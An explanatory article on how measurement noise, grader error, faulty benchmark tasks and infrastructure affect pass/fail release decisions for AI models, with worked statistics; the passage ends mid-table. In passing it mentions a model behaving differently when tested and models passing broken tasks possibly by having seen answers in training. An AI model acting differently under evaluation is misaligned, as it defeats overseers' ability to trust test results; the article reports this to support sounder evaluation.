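# Robustness of pass/fail release decisions for AI evaluation suites under measurement noise

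## What a release gate decides and what it means for the decision to be robust

Before a company releases a new AI model, or a new version of a product that runs on one, it usually tests it on an evaluation suite, which is a collection of questions, prompts and tasks, each with a rule for scoring the answer. Some companies also have a release gate, a rule fixed in advance for deciding from the results whether to release. The simplest gate compares a weighted sum of the scores with a cutoff.

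The total would rarely come out the same twice. Language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, another set of questions would have been slightly easier or harder, and another grader would have marked some answers differently. These differences don't matter much for a system far from the cutoff, but for one close to it, a shift of a point or two can turn a release into a rejection. The decision is robust if it would be the same on a fresh measurement. School and licensing exams have the same problem, since a single mark can separate a pass from a fail.

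### The rule

The candidate is the model or system version whose release the developer is deciding on. An item is one question, prompt or task in the suite, together with its scoring rule. Its score, xᵢ, lies between 0 and 1, and for many items it is simply 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Items that measure the same kind of thing form a part of the suite: all the coding tasks, say, or all the prompts that ask for dangerous help. Each item has a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to one. With n items and a cutoff c, the gate reads:

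**pass if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ c**

The left-hand side is the weighted score. Developers often choose a weight for each part of the suite and split it equally among that part's items. In a part with weight 0.3 and 100 items, each item has a weight of 0.003. If the part had only ten items, each would have a weight of 0.03, and an error on one item could decide a close case.

A weighted total lets a high score on one dimension offset a low score on another. Some gates prevent this, such as the one in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), which promotes a build only if every dimension meets its own threshold.

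In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on capabilities and safeguards, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. One of its tests consists of two long virology tasks in which an AI agent has to design the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic counts a score above 0.80 as a notable capability, so a model would pass by scoring 0.80 or lower. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other. Anthropic did not base the release decision on these scores alone. It weighed them with other evidence, including red-teaming by experts, and concluded that the model may have reached the lower of its two danger thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. It then applied the safeguards it already used for earlier models.

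Still, 0.81 is only 0.01 above the threshold, and the same card reports larger differences between two versions of the software for another virology test, a multiple-choice one with images. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the updated one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not regard these deviations as meaningful differences in capability. Both models stayed well above that test's threshold for notable capability, which is 0.221, the average score of human experts. If the threshold had been 0.57, Opus 5 would have moved from above it to below it after the update, and Mythos 5 from below it to above it.

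Other developers leave more to judgment. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company decides in advance which performance levels suggest that a model may have reached a risk threshold, but the final determination "also reflects a holistic judgment" on all the evidence. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) makes evaluations a precondition for public release but states no numeric cutoff. Under an earlier xAI framework from 2025, quoted in the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company would deploy a system if its dishonesty rate on MASK, an honesty benchmark, was below one in two.

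So a gate that decides by arithmetic alone is a simplification, at least for the gravest risks at the largest companies. It is still useful because people who make a holistic judgment also consider which side of the threshold a score is on, and they need to know whether it would be on the same side if the evaluation were repeated.

### Which score the gate is about

*Your AI Eval Isn’t a Test. It’s a Measurement* (2026), an essay for teams that build AI features, warns against carrying over the software-testing habit of treating green as safe and red as broken. A single item can pass or fail, and a suite can have a release gate, but the total over many items is an estimate with an error. That total can be read as an estimate of either of two quantities, and how far to trust the same result can depend on which one is meant.

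*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in the suite, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to them.

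Imagine a candidate that always gives the same answer to the same question, and a suite of 100 items of which it passes 88. Rerun the suite and it passes the same 88. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 0.88, with no uncertainty left. Its generalized accuracy remains uncertain, because another 100 items of the same kind might well have produced 84 passes, or 91. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, makes the corresponding point about real models: intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the choice of items, and two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. (The publication also compares methods for computing these intervals.)

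A release decision needs the score on the fixed items when the items themselves are the requirement. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company retested the model on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its safeguards) found in earlier rounds of testing. Such a regression test checks whether those particular jailbreaks still work. The same is true of an acceptance test written into a contract, where the items are the requirement because the customer and the supplier have agreed on only that list.

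The wider population is the right target when the developer wants to know how the system will behave on new requests, which is nearly always the case for a product open to the public. NIST leaves the choice to evaluators and asks only that they state which accuracy they mean. A firmer standard is possible for release gates. If the developer will announce that the model is safe or capable in general, a margin of error for the fixed items is too narrow to support that claim.

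The population for the wider target is hard to define. Few suites are random samples from any list, so deciding which items count as "similar" is partly a matter of judgment. OpenAI built one set of safety tests from real conversations that its existing models were not yet handling ideally, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A score on that set can still generalize to other hard conversations of that type, and the cutoff has to suit them. In another test, of resistance to jailbreaks, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This shifts the target towards attacks that the tested model had not seen in training.

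The candidate's true score is the average score it would get over all the items and runs that the developer wants the gate to represent. The margin is the distance between the true score and the cutoff. The developer can't observe either directly, so a candidate with a measured score of 0.87 against a cutoff of 0.85 may have a true score of 0.84.

### Flip probability, decision consistency and decision accuracy

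The flip probability belongs to one candidate. It is the chance that two measurements of that candidate give opposite decisions. Let P be the chance that a single measurement ends in a pass. Two independent measurements under the same conditions disagree if the candidate passes and then fails, or fails and then passes, so

**flip probability = 2P(1 − P)**

The chance that two measurements of a candidate disagree is about 2% at P = 0.99, 18% at P = 0.9, and 50% at P = 0.5, which is the maximum. This differs from the chance of a wrong decision. A candidate that deserves to pass and has P = 0.9 fails 10% of the time, but two measurements of it disagree 18% of the time.

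Readers can't interpret a flip probability, such as "the decision flips 4% of the time", unless they know what changes between the two measurements. It could be the model's answers on the same items, the items, the grader, or all of these together. For example, a candidate that always repeats its answers has a flip probability of zero if the developer only reruns the suite with the same grader, but it may have a large one if the developer draws new items.

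Decision consistency is the share of candidates in a group that get the same decision from two equivalent tests. It equals the average of 1 − 2P(1 − P) over the group, where P is a candidate's probability of passing. This average can hide how inconsistent the decisions are for candidates near the cutoff. Suppose that eight of ten candidates are far from the cutoff, with P at 0.99 or 0.01, and the other two are close to it, with P = 0.6. Decision consistency is about 89%, but each of the two close candidates has only a 52% chance of getting the same decision twice, hardly better than a coin toss, and the close candidates are the ones people argue about. Decision consistency in one group is also a poor guide to decision consistency in another. The same suite will look more consistent to a team that tests models of very different ability than to one that tests small revisions of a single model.

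Decision accuracy is the share of candidates whose decision matches the one their true score deserves. It depends on the correct decision, which no pair of measurements can establish. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) similarly assumes that each candidate is acceptable or unacceptable under some deployment criterion, such as a safety requirement, regardless of its test results, which are only an imperfect guide to that status.

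A useless gate can have high accuracy. Pollanen considers a pool with 1,000 flawed candidates for every 10 good ones, as might happen when a training run leaves behind hundreds of intermediate versions. A gate that rejects everything in this pool is right about 99% of the time and is perfectly consistent. It therefore makes sense to measure how often a gate releases a candidate it should have held back separately from how often it holds back one it should have released. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) calls these the false-ship rate and the false-kill rate.

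The false-ship rate in that paper is the share of releases that are mistakes, whereas Pollanen's false-clearance probability is the share of unacceptable candidates that the gate clears. The two differ widely in the lopsided pool. If the gate clears all 10 good candidates and 1% of the 1,000 flawed ones, the false-clearance probability is 1%, but 10 of the 20 releases are flawed, so the false-ship rate is 50%. Pollanen calculates that for 99% of the cleared candidates in this pool to be good, a good candidate must be about 10,000 times as likely to pass the gate as a flawed one.

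### A gate can be consistent and wrong

Suppose a company sells an assistant that answers customers' requests, half of them short and half long, and wants its gate to represent both. All 200 items in the suite come from the short requests. The candidate handles 94% of short requests and 70% of long ones, so its true score is 0.82. This is below the cutoff of 0.85, so the candidate should fail.

The candidate scores 0.94 on average on the suite and needs 170 passes out of 200 to reach the cutoff. If the items pass or fail independently, it misses the cutoff less than once in 100,000 measurements. The candidate will pass again if the company reruns the suite or replaces every item with a new short request. The flip probability is practically zero, but the decision is wrong every time. Adding another thousand short requests would lower the flip probability further without correcting the decision.

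OpenAI corrected an error of this kind on 22 September 2026, less than three weeks after publishing the GPT-6 Astra system card, when it revised the model's results on HealthBench, a benchmark of conversations about health, because of a misconfiguration. Repeating the evaluation with the same settings would not have removed the error. Tests for dangerous capabilities tend to underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI treats a single attempt to draw out a capability as a lower bound, because better prompting and tools may bring out more.

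Repeating an evaluation reveals only the errors that vary between repetitions. It does not show whether the items represent the work or whether the scoring rule rewards the right thing, and those questions come first. *Your AI Eval Isn’t a Test. It’s a Measurement* states that statistics cannot fix an evaluation that precisely measures the wrong thing. A low flip probability is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a decision that people can rely on.

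### The running example

The later calculations use an invented suite of 500 items in three parts. Task items test whether the candidate completes ordinary work correctly, safety items test whether it responds acceptably to risky requests, and honesty items test whether it avoids deceiving the user. Each item scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A part's true pass rate is the candidate's average pass rate over repeated runs and over all items of that kind, including those not in the suite.

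| Part | Items | Weight of the part | Weight of one item | True pass rate | Contribution to the true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 300 | 0.5 | 0.00167 | 0.82 | 0.410 |
| Safety | 100 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.94 | 0.282 |
| Honesty | 100 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.88 | 0.176 |
| Whole suite | 500 | 1.0 | | | 0.868 |

The cutoff is 0.85 and the candidate's true score is 0.868, so the candidate should pass, with a margin of 0.018. With 500 items, that decision looks safe, and later sections test whether it is.

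## Finding and measuring the sources of noise

Five things can move a measured score away from the true score: which items the developer drew, how the candidate happened to answer them, mistakes by the grader, faults in the items, and the machines and software that run the evaluation. Some of the errors raise the score about as often as they lower it, so they average out over enough items or runs. Other errors, like the one in the suite of short requests, shift the score in the same direction every time, and a larger suite does not correct them.

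| Source | How to measure it | Do more items help? | Do more runs help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | Compare the average scores of the items | Yes | No |
| Varying answers | Collect several answers to each item | Yes | Yes |
| Grader errors | Grade the same answers again, and compare the grades with careful human labels | Only against scatter | Only against scatter |
| Wrong answer keys and broken tests | Audit a random sample of items | Not if the new items have the same faults | No |
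| Infrastructure | Run the same candidate on different setups | Only against scatter | Only against scatter |

### Splitting the variance between items and answers

On a given item, a candidate has some probability of passing, pᵢ, and a single answer turns that probability into a 1 or a 0. A developer who draws an item at random and collects one answer therefore meets chance twice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two steps by writing the score as

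**xᵢ = pᵢ + εᵢ**

where εᵢ is the luck of the single answer. This luck averages zero on every item, so it is uncorrelated with pᵢ and the two variances add up:

**variance of one score = variance of pᵢ across items + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)**

The variance of pᵢ is the item variance, which exists because some items are harder than others. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the answer variance. If the developer uses n equally weighted items and averages K answers to each, then

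**variance of the total = (item variance + answer variance ÷ K) ÷ n**

Adding items reduces both terms, while collecting more answers per item reduces only the answer variance. If the gate concerns only the fixed items in the suite, the item variance drops out, and collecting K answers per item divides the remaining variance by K. In a suite with several parts, the formula applies within each part.

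Miller gives the example of a suite whose pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The item variance is then 1/12 and the answer variance 1/6. Two answers per item cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises raising K, the number of answers per item, until the answer variance divided by K is small compared with the item variance. For multiple-choice items that need no written reasoning, the developer can sometimes skip the sampling and use the probability that the model assigns to the correct option as the score, which removes the answer variance.

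A developer who collects ten answers to each of 300 items and treats them as 3,000 independent results will calculate a margin of error that is much too narrow, because repeated answers to the same item are not independent.

For pass/fail items, the two components always add up to S(1 − S), where S is the true pass rate. A single run is therefore enough to estimate the total variance, but splitting it requires at least two answers per item. With exactly two, the answer variance is half the share of items on which the two scores differ. Suppose the candidate in the running example answers the 300 task items twice and 44 of the scores change. The answer variance is then 0.073. The total variance for a pass rate of 0.82 is 0.148, which leaves about 0.074 for the items.

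With more than two answers per item, the developer averages the variances within items to get the answer variance. The variance of the item averages overestimates the item variance because it includes random variation in the K answers to each item, so the developer subtracts the answer variance divided by K. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares two models on mathematics problems, with five answers per problem. Without this correction, the estimate of the item variance was typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 problems.

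A common shortcut for estimating answer noise is to run the whole suite several times and measure how much the totals vary. With few runs, this estimate is poor. In Wang's simulation of 100 items and five runs, its variance was about 500 times that of an estimate made from the item scores. The totals are still useful because they also reflect anything that affects many items in the same run, which the calculation from item scores misses. If the totals vary clearly more than expected from the item scores, something that affects many items is changing between runs.

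### How large the two components are

Wang measured answer noise and item noise on many benchmarks, using millions of scored answers and more than 100,000 pairs of models, and found that answer noise is usually larger. This finding applies to paired differences, in which two models answer the same items and one score is subtracted from the other. It does not by itself show that a release gate mostly needs more runs. A problem that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, so much of the item variance cancels in the difference, while the answer noise is independent between models and adds up. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the item part of the standard error was typically less than half the answer part, and it was about a sixth in a comparison of two training runs that started from the same model.

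When a gate compares one model's score with a fixed cutoff, all of the item variance stays in the result because there is no second model's score to subtract. Wang's benchmarks also all score correctness, so the pattern may not hold for safety or honesty items.

Wang does give a useful starting point for a single candidate. Among models of similar accuracy, the items' pass probabilities closely follow a U-shaped curve, the beta distribution with parameters S and 1 − S, in which most items are either nearly always passed or nearly always failed. Under that distribution the item variance and the answer variance are equal, each being half of S(1 − S). Extra answers then buy less than in Miller's example:

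| Answers per item | Variance left in Miller's example | Variance left with an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 75% |
| 4 | 50% | 63% |
| 10 | 40% | 55% |
| No limit | 33% | 50% |

The running example has a standard error of about 0.015 with one answer per item. If its variance splits evenly between variation across items and variation across answers to the same item, two answers per item reduce the standard error to 0.013, and further answers can't bring it below 0.010. Doubling the number of items in every part would reach 0.010 with one answer each. New items therefore reduce the standard error more per answer, though writing and checking them takes more work than rerunning existing ones.

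Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured answer noise on its own in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used SWE-bench Verified, in which an AI agent tries to fix 500 real software issues and automated tests check each fix. They combined three models, two scaffolds (the programs that let a model use tools) and two temperature settings into twelve configurations, and ran each one ten times on all 500 issues, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points in the median configuration. That is close to the running example's margin of 1.8 points, although a candidate that passes 87% of its items would vary somewhat less than these agents, which solved between 16% and 64%.

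Every run used the same tasks, so these figures leave out item noise. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. At that pass rate, the standard error for a fresh set of 500 tasks would be 2.1 points, so variation in the agent's answers accounts for about half of the variance, matching the predicted even split. Another agent solved 63.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and variation in its answers accounts for only about a quarter of the variance. A developer who reported the spread over reruns as the full uncertainty would understate the standard error by about 30% for the first agent and 50% for the second.

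Agents vary this much because a small early difference can change the rest of the run. In one case from the study, two runs of the same model reasoned identically for the first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), then phrased the next step differently. One run searched a single file and then put its change in the wrong place. The other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Single items can be much noisier than the total score suggests. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026), a benchmark for coding assistants, ran the same model five times on 16 scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user. Of these 32 scenario points, 15 passed the formal checks in all five runs, one failed in all five, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. Yet the overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100. The index averages six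 scores, five from an AI judge and one from the formal checks. That one score caused 60.5% of the index's variance, so the pass rate on the formal checks must have moved by roughly four or five points from run to run. A release gate on the formal checks alone would have been far noisier than a gate on the index.

### Why a lower temperature does not solve the problem

Setting a model's temperature to 0 does not remove the answer noise in practice. The temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each next token, and at 0 the model should always choose the most likely one. But rounding in the computer's arithmetic depends on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, and differences in rounding can change which token is most likely. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of at least a point at temperature 0, no smaller than at the models' usual settings. For one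 model, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 points at its usual setting to 1.2 points at temperature 0.

Even a perfectly repeatable candidate would not give a better estimate of performance on new items. In Miller's example, pass probabilities are evenly spread. If each item is a true/false question, setting the temperature to 0 turns every probability above one half into 1 and every other into 0. The answer variance falls to zero, but the item variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the previous total variance. Reruns now agree perfectly, but the score is as uncertain as before, and repeating the questions no longer reduces that uncertainty.

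Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the true score. If the pass probabilities are spread evenly between one third and 1, the average is 0.67 at the normal temperature and 0.75 at temperature 0, so a candidate could fail a cutoff of 0.70 at the normal temperature and pass it at temperature 0. The score can also fall, as it did for one of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, from 31.4% to 20.4%. The developer should test at the temperature that users will get.

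### When the grader is wrong

Suppose that a grader marks each answer wrongly with probability e, whether the answer is good or bad. A share S of the answers is good, and the grader passes a good answer with probability 1 − e. It also passes a bad answer with probability e. The average measured score is then

**S(1 − e) + (1 − S)e = (1 − 2e)S + e**

With e = 0.03, the running example's true score of 0.868 becomes 0.846, which is below the cutoff of 0.85. The grader is as likely to mark a good answer wrong as to mark a bad answer right, but there are many more good answers, so its errors subtract 0.026 from the score and add only 0.004. An error rate just under 2.5% would be enough to lower the average score to the cutoff.

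The grader's mistakes also raise the standard error slightly, from 0.0147 to 0.0159. The shift is the larger problem, and adding items does not reduce it. If the items are independent, this candidate wrongly fails about 60% of the time with 500 items and more than 99% of the time with 50,000.

Few graders make both kinds of mistake equally often. The sensitivity, q₁, is the probability that the grader passes a good answer, and the specificity, q₀, is the probability that it fails a bad one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these two numbers to describe the AI judges that now grade many evaluations. The average measured score is

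**q₁S + (1 − q₀)(1 − S)**

An imperfect judge overrates weak candidates and underrates strong ones. The true score at which overrating gives way to underrating depends on the judge's two error rates. If the judge passes 90% of good answers (a sensitivity of 0.9) and fails 70% of bad ones (a specificity of 0.7), that score is 0.75. A lenient judge can pass a candidate that should fail. If it passes 99% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, a candidate with a true score of 0.84 gets 0.864 on average, which clears any cutoff between those two scores.

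When the developer knows the sensitivity and specificity, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests undoes the shift:

**corrected score = (measured score + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)**

For the symmetric grader this gives (0.846 − 0.03) ÷ 0.94 = 0.868. Lowering the cutoff to 0.829 instead of adjusting the scores would lead to the same decision. A developer who chose the cutoff by looking at scores from the same judge may already have made part of this adjustment without noticing, in which case applying it in full would overcorrect.

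The developer usually has to estimate both rates by comparing the judge with human labels, and the estimates bring their own error. Write V for the variance of the measured score, m₁ for the number of labelled answers that are really good, and m₀ for the number that are really bad. Following Lee and colleagues, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

**[V + S²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − S)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²**

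In the running example, 100 good and 100 bad answers with human labels would give the corrected score a standard error of 0.023, compared with 0.015 for a perfect grader. The correction brings the average back above the cutoff, but the noise is now larger than the margin. Labelling more good answers helps because they make up most of the score. With 174 good and 26 bad answers, about what a random sample of 200 would contain, the standard error is 0.021. Lee and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing the mix that starts with a pilot of about ten labels of each kind. Even if the developer knew both rates exactly, the standard error would still be 0.017, because dividing by 0.94 increases the noise along with the score.

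Lee and colleagues compare this method with prediction-powered inference, a more general family of methods that combine many machine labels with a few human ones. Those methods can have lower variance, but they can become biased when the labelled answers differ in kind from the tested ones. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the mix of good and bad answers changes, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They may not stay the same when a new candidate writes in a new style or comes from the same family as the judge. In *AgentLens*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same pairs of sessions, one from each model. They picked different winners in 23% of comparisons. Each judge favoured its own family in 18% of comparisons, and each favoured the other's in 5%. Collecting fresh labels for each candidate is therefore safer than reusing the error rates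 from an old one.

### How the wording of the rules changes an AI judge's verdicts

Comparing a judge with human labels shows its error rates under one set of instructions. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested how rewording a judge's instructions without changing their meaning affects its verdicts. They gave AI judges records of an agent's actions and a written safety policy, and asked for a verdict of safe or unsafe. They then reworded the policy, and three human annotators checked that each rewrite meant the same as the original.

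Even with identical wording at temperature 0, between 0.7% and 6.8% of the judges' repeated verdicts disagreed. Weng and colleagues subtracted this background rate from the flip rate after rewording. Among four small, cheap judges, the largest flip rate beyond the background was 10.4%, for Gemini 3 Flash after a rewrite that changed only the sentence structure. The other three judges were most sensitive to moving the policy's exceptions to the front, which flipped up to 9.1% of their verdicts beyond the background. Between 2.9% and 7.4% of the items changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass.

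GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger judge, had no excess flips, so better models seem to help with this problem. It still disagreed with itself in 6.3% of repeats, and 31% of its flips were on clear cases under rewrites that should have changed nothing. Weng and colleagues count these flips as unreasonable, but many of them may be the judge's ordinary inconsistency, since its flips did not exceed the background rate.

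A developer can average out the judge's inconsistency between repeats by grading each answer several times. If the judge grades each of the K answers separately, its inconsistency is already part of the measured answer variance. Repeated grading doesn't average out the effect of the policy's wording, because every item shares that wording. When Weng and colleagues added irrelevant notes to the policy, such as version numbers, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. If a harmless edit turned 5% of the running example's safety passes into failures, the weighted score would fall by 0.014, from 0.868 to 0.854, removing nearly all of the margin. The developer can detect such an effect by grading the same set of answers under several equivalent wordings. Averaging over the wordings should also make the result depend less on any one of them, but Weng and colleagues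 leave testing this to future work.

### Wrong answer keys and broken tests

Automated tests, like other graders, can be consistently wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, each of which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features that the task had not asked for. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. Rerunning the tests would not have exposed them, because a correct solution fails such a test every time.

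Because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, the audit was good at finding tests that are too strict but poor at finding tests that are too lenient. A later audit of the newer SWE-Bench Pro found both. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and the company withdrew its earlier recommendation of it. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, while five engineers separately reviewed each task. The agent-led review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agent-led review in 4.1%.

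The best models had by then reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least a tenth of the benchmark is broken tasks that these models pass. The tests may be too lenient, or the models may have seen the answers in training. The second explanation fits the earlier audit, in which GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

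A few faulty items can overturn a close decision. If 11 of the 500 items in the running example rejected every correct answer, and those 11 were spread over the parts in proportion to their size, the expected score would fall from 0.868 to 0.849. To estimate such an effect, the developer should audit a random sample that includes items the candidate passed, because an audit of failures alone can only raise the score.

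Repairing faulty tasks also changes the meaning of a cutoff. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their ranking hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.958). A repair can therefore move an unchanged agent across a fixed cutoff even when it barely affects the leaderboard.

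### Infrastructure

An agent's score also depends on the computing resources it is given. According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource allocations and found a gap of 6 percentage points in scores between the most and the least generous. Up to about three times the resources that the tasks specify, the extra resources mainly prevented spurious failures. Beyond that, they helped agents solve problems that they could not solve before. The developer therefore has to choose the allocation as part of the gate, preferably to match what the product will have.

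Where a model is hosted can matter just as much. In *AgentLens*, GLM-5.1 scored 67.3 on the company's own servers and 60.6 through an outside provider, a gap about seven times the standard deviation between runs. Kimi K2.6 came last with 28.1. According to the written reviews, most of its trouble came from a fault at the provider that garbled the model's tool calls. More runs through the same provider would have confirmed the low score.

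An occasional crash resembles answer noise but can only lower the score, so averaging over more runs removes the scatter and leaves the loss. Logging timeouts, crashes and malformed requests separately from ordinary failures shows how large that loss is. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps conditions from drifting between runs by restoring each application to the same initial state before every task and fixing the software versions, settings and starting data. This makes runs comparable, but any fault in the fixed setup will recur in all of them. A model that behaves differently when tested also causes a systematic error that repeating the test cannot reveal.

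Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show which old results are still usable after a change. If the tasks, the tools or the agent's computing resources change, the agents have to run again. If only the tests or the judge change, the stored attempts can be regraded. If only the documentation changes, the old scores remain valid. Version 4.0 gave every task an eight-hour time limit, repaired 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that all the latest models solved every time. Removing easy tasks lowers the average score of every strong candidate, so a gate that uses such a suite needs a new cutoff for the new version.

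## Calculating how likely one candidate's decision is to flip

A candidate's flip probability depends on its margin and on the standard error of its weighted score. The method below assumes that noise on one item is independent of noise on the others. Real suites often violate this assumption, which usually makes the score noisier than the method estimates.

### The calculation for a fresh set of items

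Take a part of the suite with weight W, n items and a true pass rate S. With one answer per item, its measured pass rate has a variance of S(1 − S)/n. Weighting the part by W multiplies the variance by W², and the variances of independent parts add up:

**variance of the weighted score = sum over the parts of W² × S(1 − S) ÷ n**

For the running example this gives:

| Part | W² | S(1 − S) | n | Contribution to the variance |
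|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.25 | 0.1476 | 300 | 0.000123 |
| Safety | 0.09 | 0.0564 | 100 | 0.000051 |
| Honesty | 0.04 | 0.1056 | 100 | 0.000042 |
| Whole suite | | | 500 | 0.000216 |

The standard error is 0.0147, the square root of the total variance, so the margin of 0.018 is 1.22 standard errors. A sum of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution, so the candidate passes, meaning noise lowers its score by less than 1.22 standard errors, with probability P = 0.89. The flip probability is therefore 2 × 0.89 × 0.11, or about 20%.

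So this candidate, which deserves to pass, fails about one measurement in nine. If two teams each wrote their own 500 items to the same specification, they would reach opposite decisions about one time in five. The flip probability falls quickly as the margin grows:

| Margin in standard errors | Margin in the running example | Chance of passing | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
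| 0.5 | 0.007 | 69% | 43% |
| 1 | 0.015 | 84% | 27% |
| 1.22 | 0.018 | 89% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.029 | 98% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.044 | 99.9% | 0.3% |

If items can earn partial credit, the developer should replace S(1 − S) with the variance of the item scores, which is smaller. Miller points out that Meta used the pass/fail formula even for partial-credit scores in its Llama 3 report, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

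### Starting from a measured score

In practice the developer has only the measured pass rates. One option is to put them into the formula in place of the true ones. Another is the bootstrap, which imitates a fresh draw of items by resampling the items the developer already has:

1. In each part, draw as many items as the part contains, at random and with replacement, so that some items appear twice and others not at all. If an item has several answers, keep them together.
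2. Calculate the weighted score of the resampled suite.
3. Note whether it reaches the cutoff.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The share of passes is the estimate of P, and 2P(1 − P) is the estimate of the flip probability.

The resampling has to be done separately within each part of the suite, because a new version would again have 300 task, 100 safety and 100 honesty items. Resampling from all 500 at once would let those numbers vary and add noise that a real repetition would not have.

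Suppose the candidate passes 246 task items, 94 safety items and 88 honesty items, for a measured score of exactly 0.868. The bootstrap then gives the same answers as the formula, about 0.89 and 20%. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages over many items. The bootstrap is more useful when the rule is too complicated for a formula, for instance when the gate also requires a minimum score in each part.

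Both methods treat the measured score as the true score, but the measured score is typically off by about one standard error, which here is nearly as large as the margin. If the same candidate had been a little unlucky and scored 0.853, the bootstrap would have estimated its flip probability at about 49%; if it had been equally lucky and scored 0.883, the estimate would have been about 2%. The candidate's actual flip probability is 20% in both cases.

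A developer who has just seen a pass usually wants to know how likely a second measurement is to agree. The second score will differ from the first because both contain noise, so the difference between them has twice the variance of a single score. If the developer has no other information about the candidate, and z is the measured margin in standard errors, then

**chance that a repeat gives the same decision = Φ(z ÷ √2)**

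where Φ is the normal distribution function. The same formula appears in *Reverse‐Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* as the probability that a repeated medical study finds an effect in the same direction, a measure that Killeen proposed. For a measured margin of 1.22 standard errors it gives 0.81. The bootstrap's 0.89 is too optimistic as an answer to this question, because it allows for noise in the second measurement only.

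The remaining 19% happens to be close to the 20% calculated from the true score, but the two figures diverge at larger margins. At a measured margin of two standard errors, the bootstrap's flip probability is 4%, while the chance that a repeat contradicts the first decision is 8%. At three standard errors, the figures are 0.3% and 1.7%. The bootstrap therefore gives its lowest flip probabilities to candidates that measured far from the cutoff, even though some of them scored that far away only by chance.

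For the same reason, *Statistical reproducibility for pairwise t-tests in pharmaceutical research* (Simkus, Coolen and colleagues, 2021) treats repeating a drug test as a prediction problem. Its version of the bootstrap adds each value it draws to the data before drawing the next. For pass/fail items, a developer can do something similar by drawing a score from the part, returning it with a copy, and repeating until there are n new scores. This roughly doubles the variance and gives 0.81 in the example. In the paper's simulations, results close to the test's threshold were least likely to be repeated.

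### Rerunning the same items

If the developer keeps the same items and only collects new answers, the standard error no longer includes the item variance. Suppose that half of the variance in the running example comes from the items and half from the answers. The standard error for reruns is then 0.0104 instead of 0.0147.

Fixing the set of 500 items also changes the margin, because the candidate's long-run average becomes its average on those items instead of the population average of 0.868. Some sets are a little harder than the population and some a little easier, so this average varies between sets, with a standard deviation of 0.0104 in this case.

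| What the second measurement redraws | Flip probability |
|---|---|
| Items and answers | 20% |
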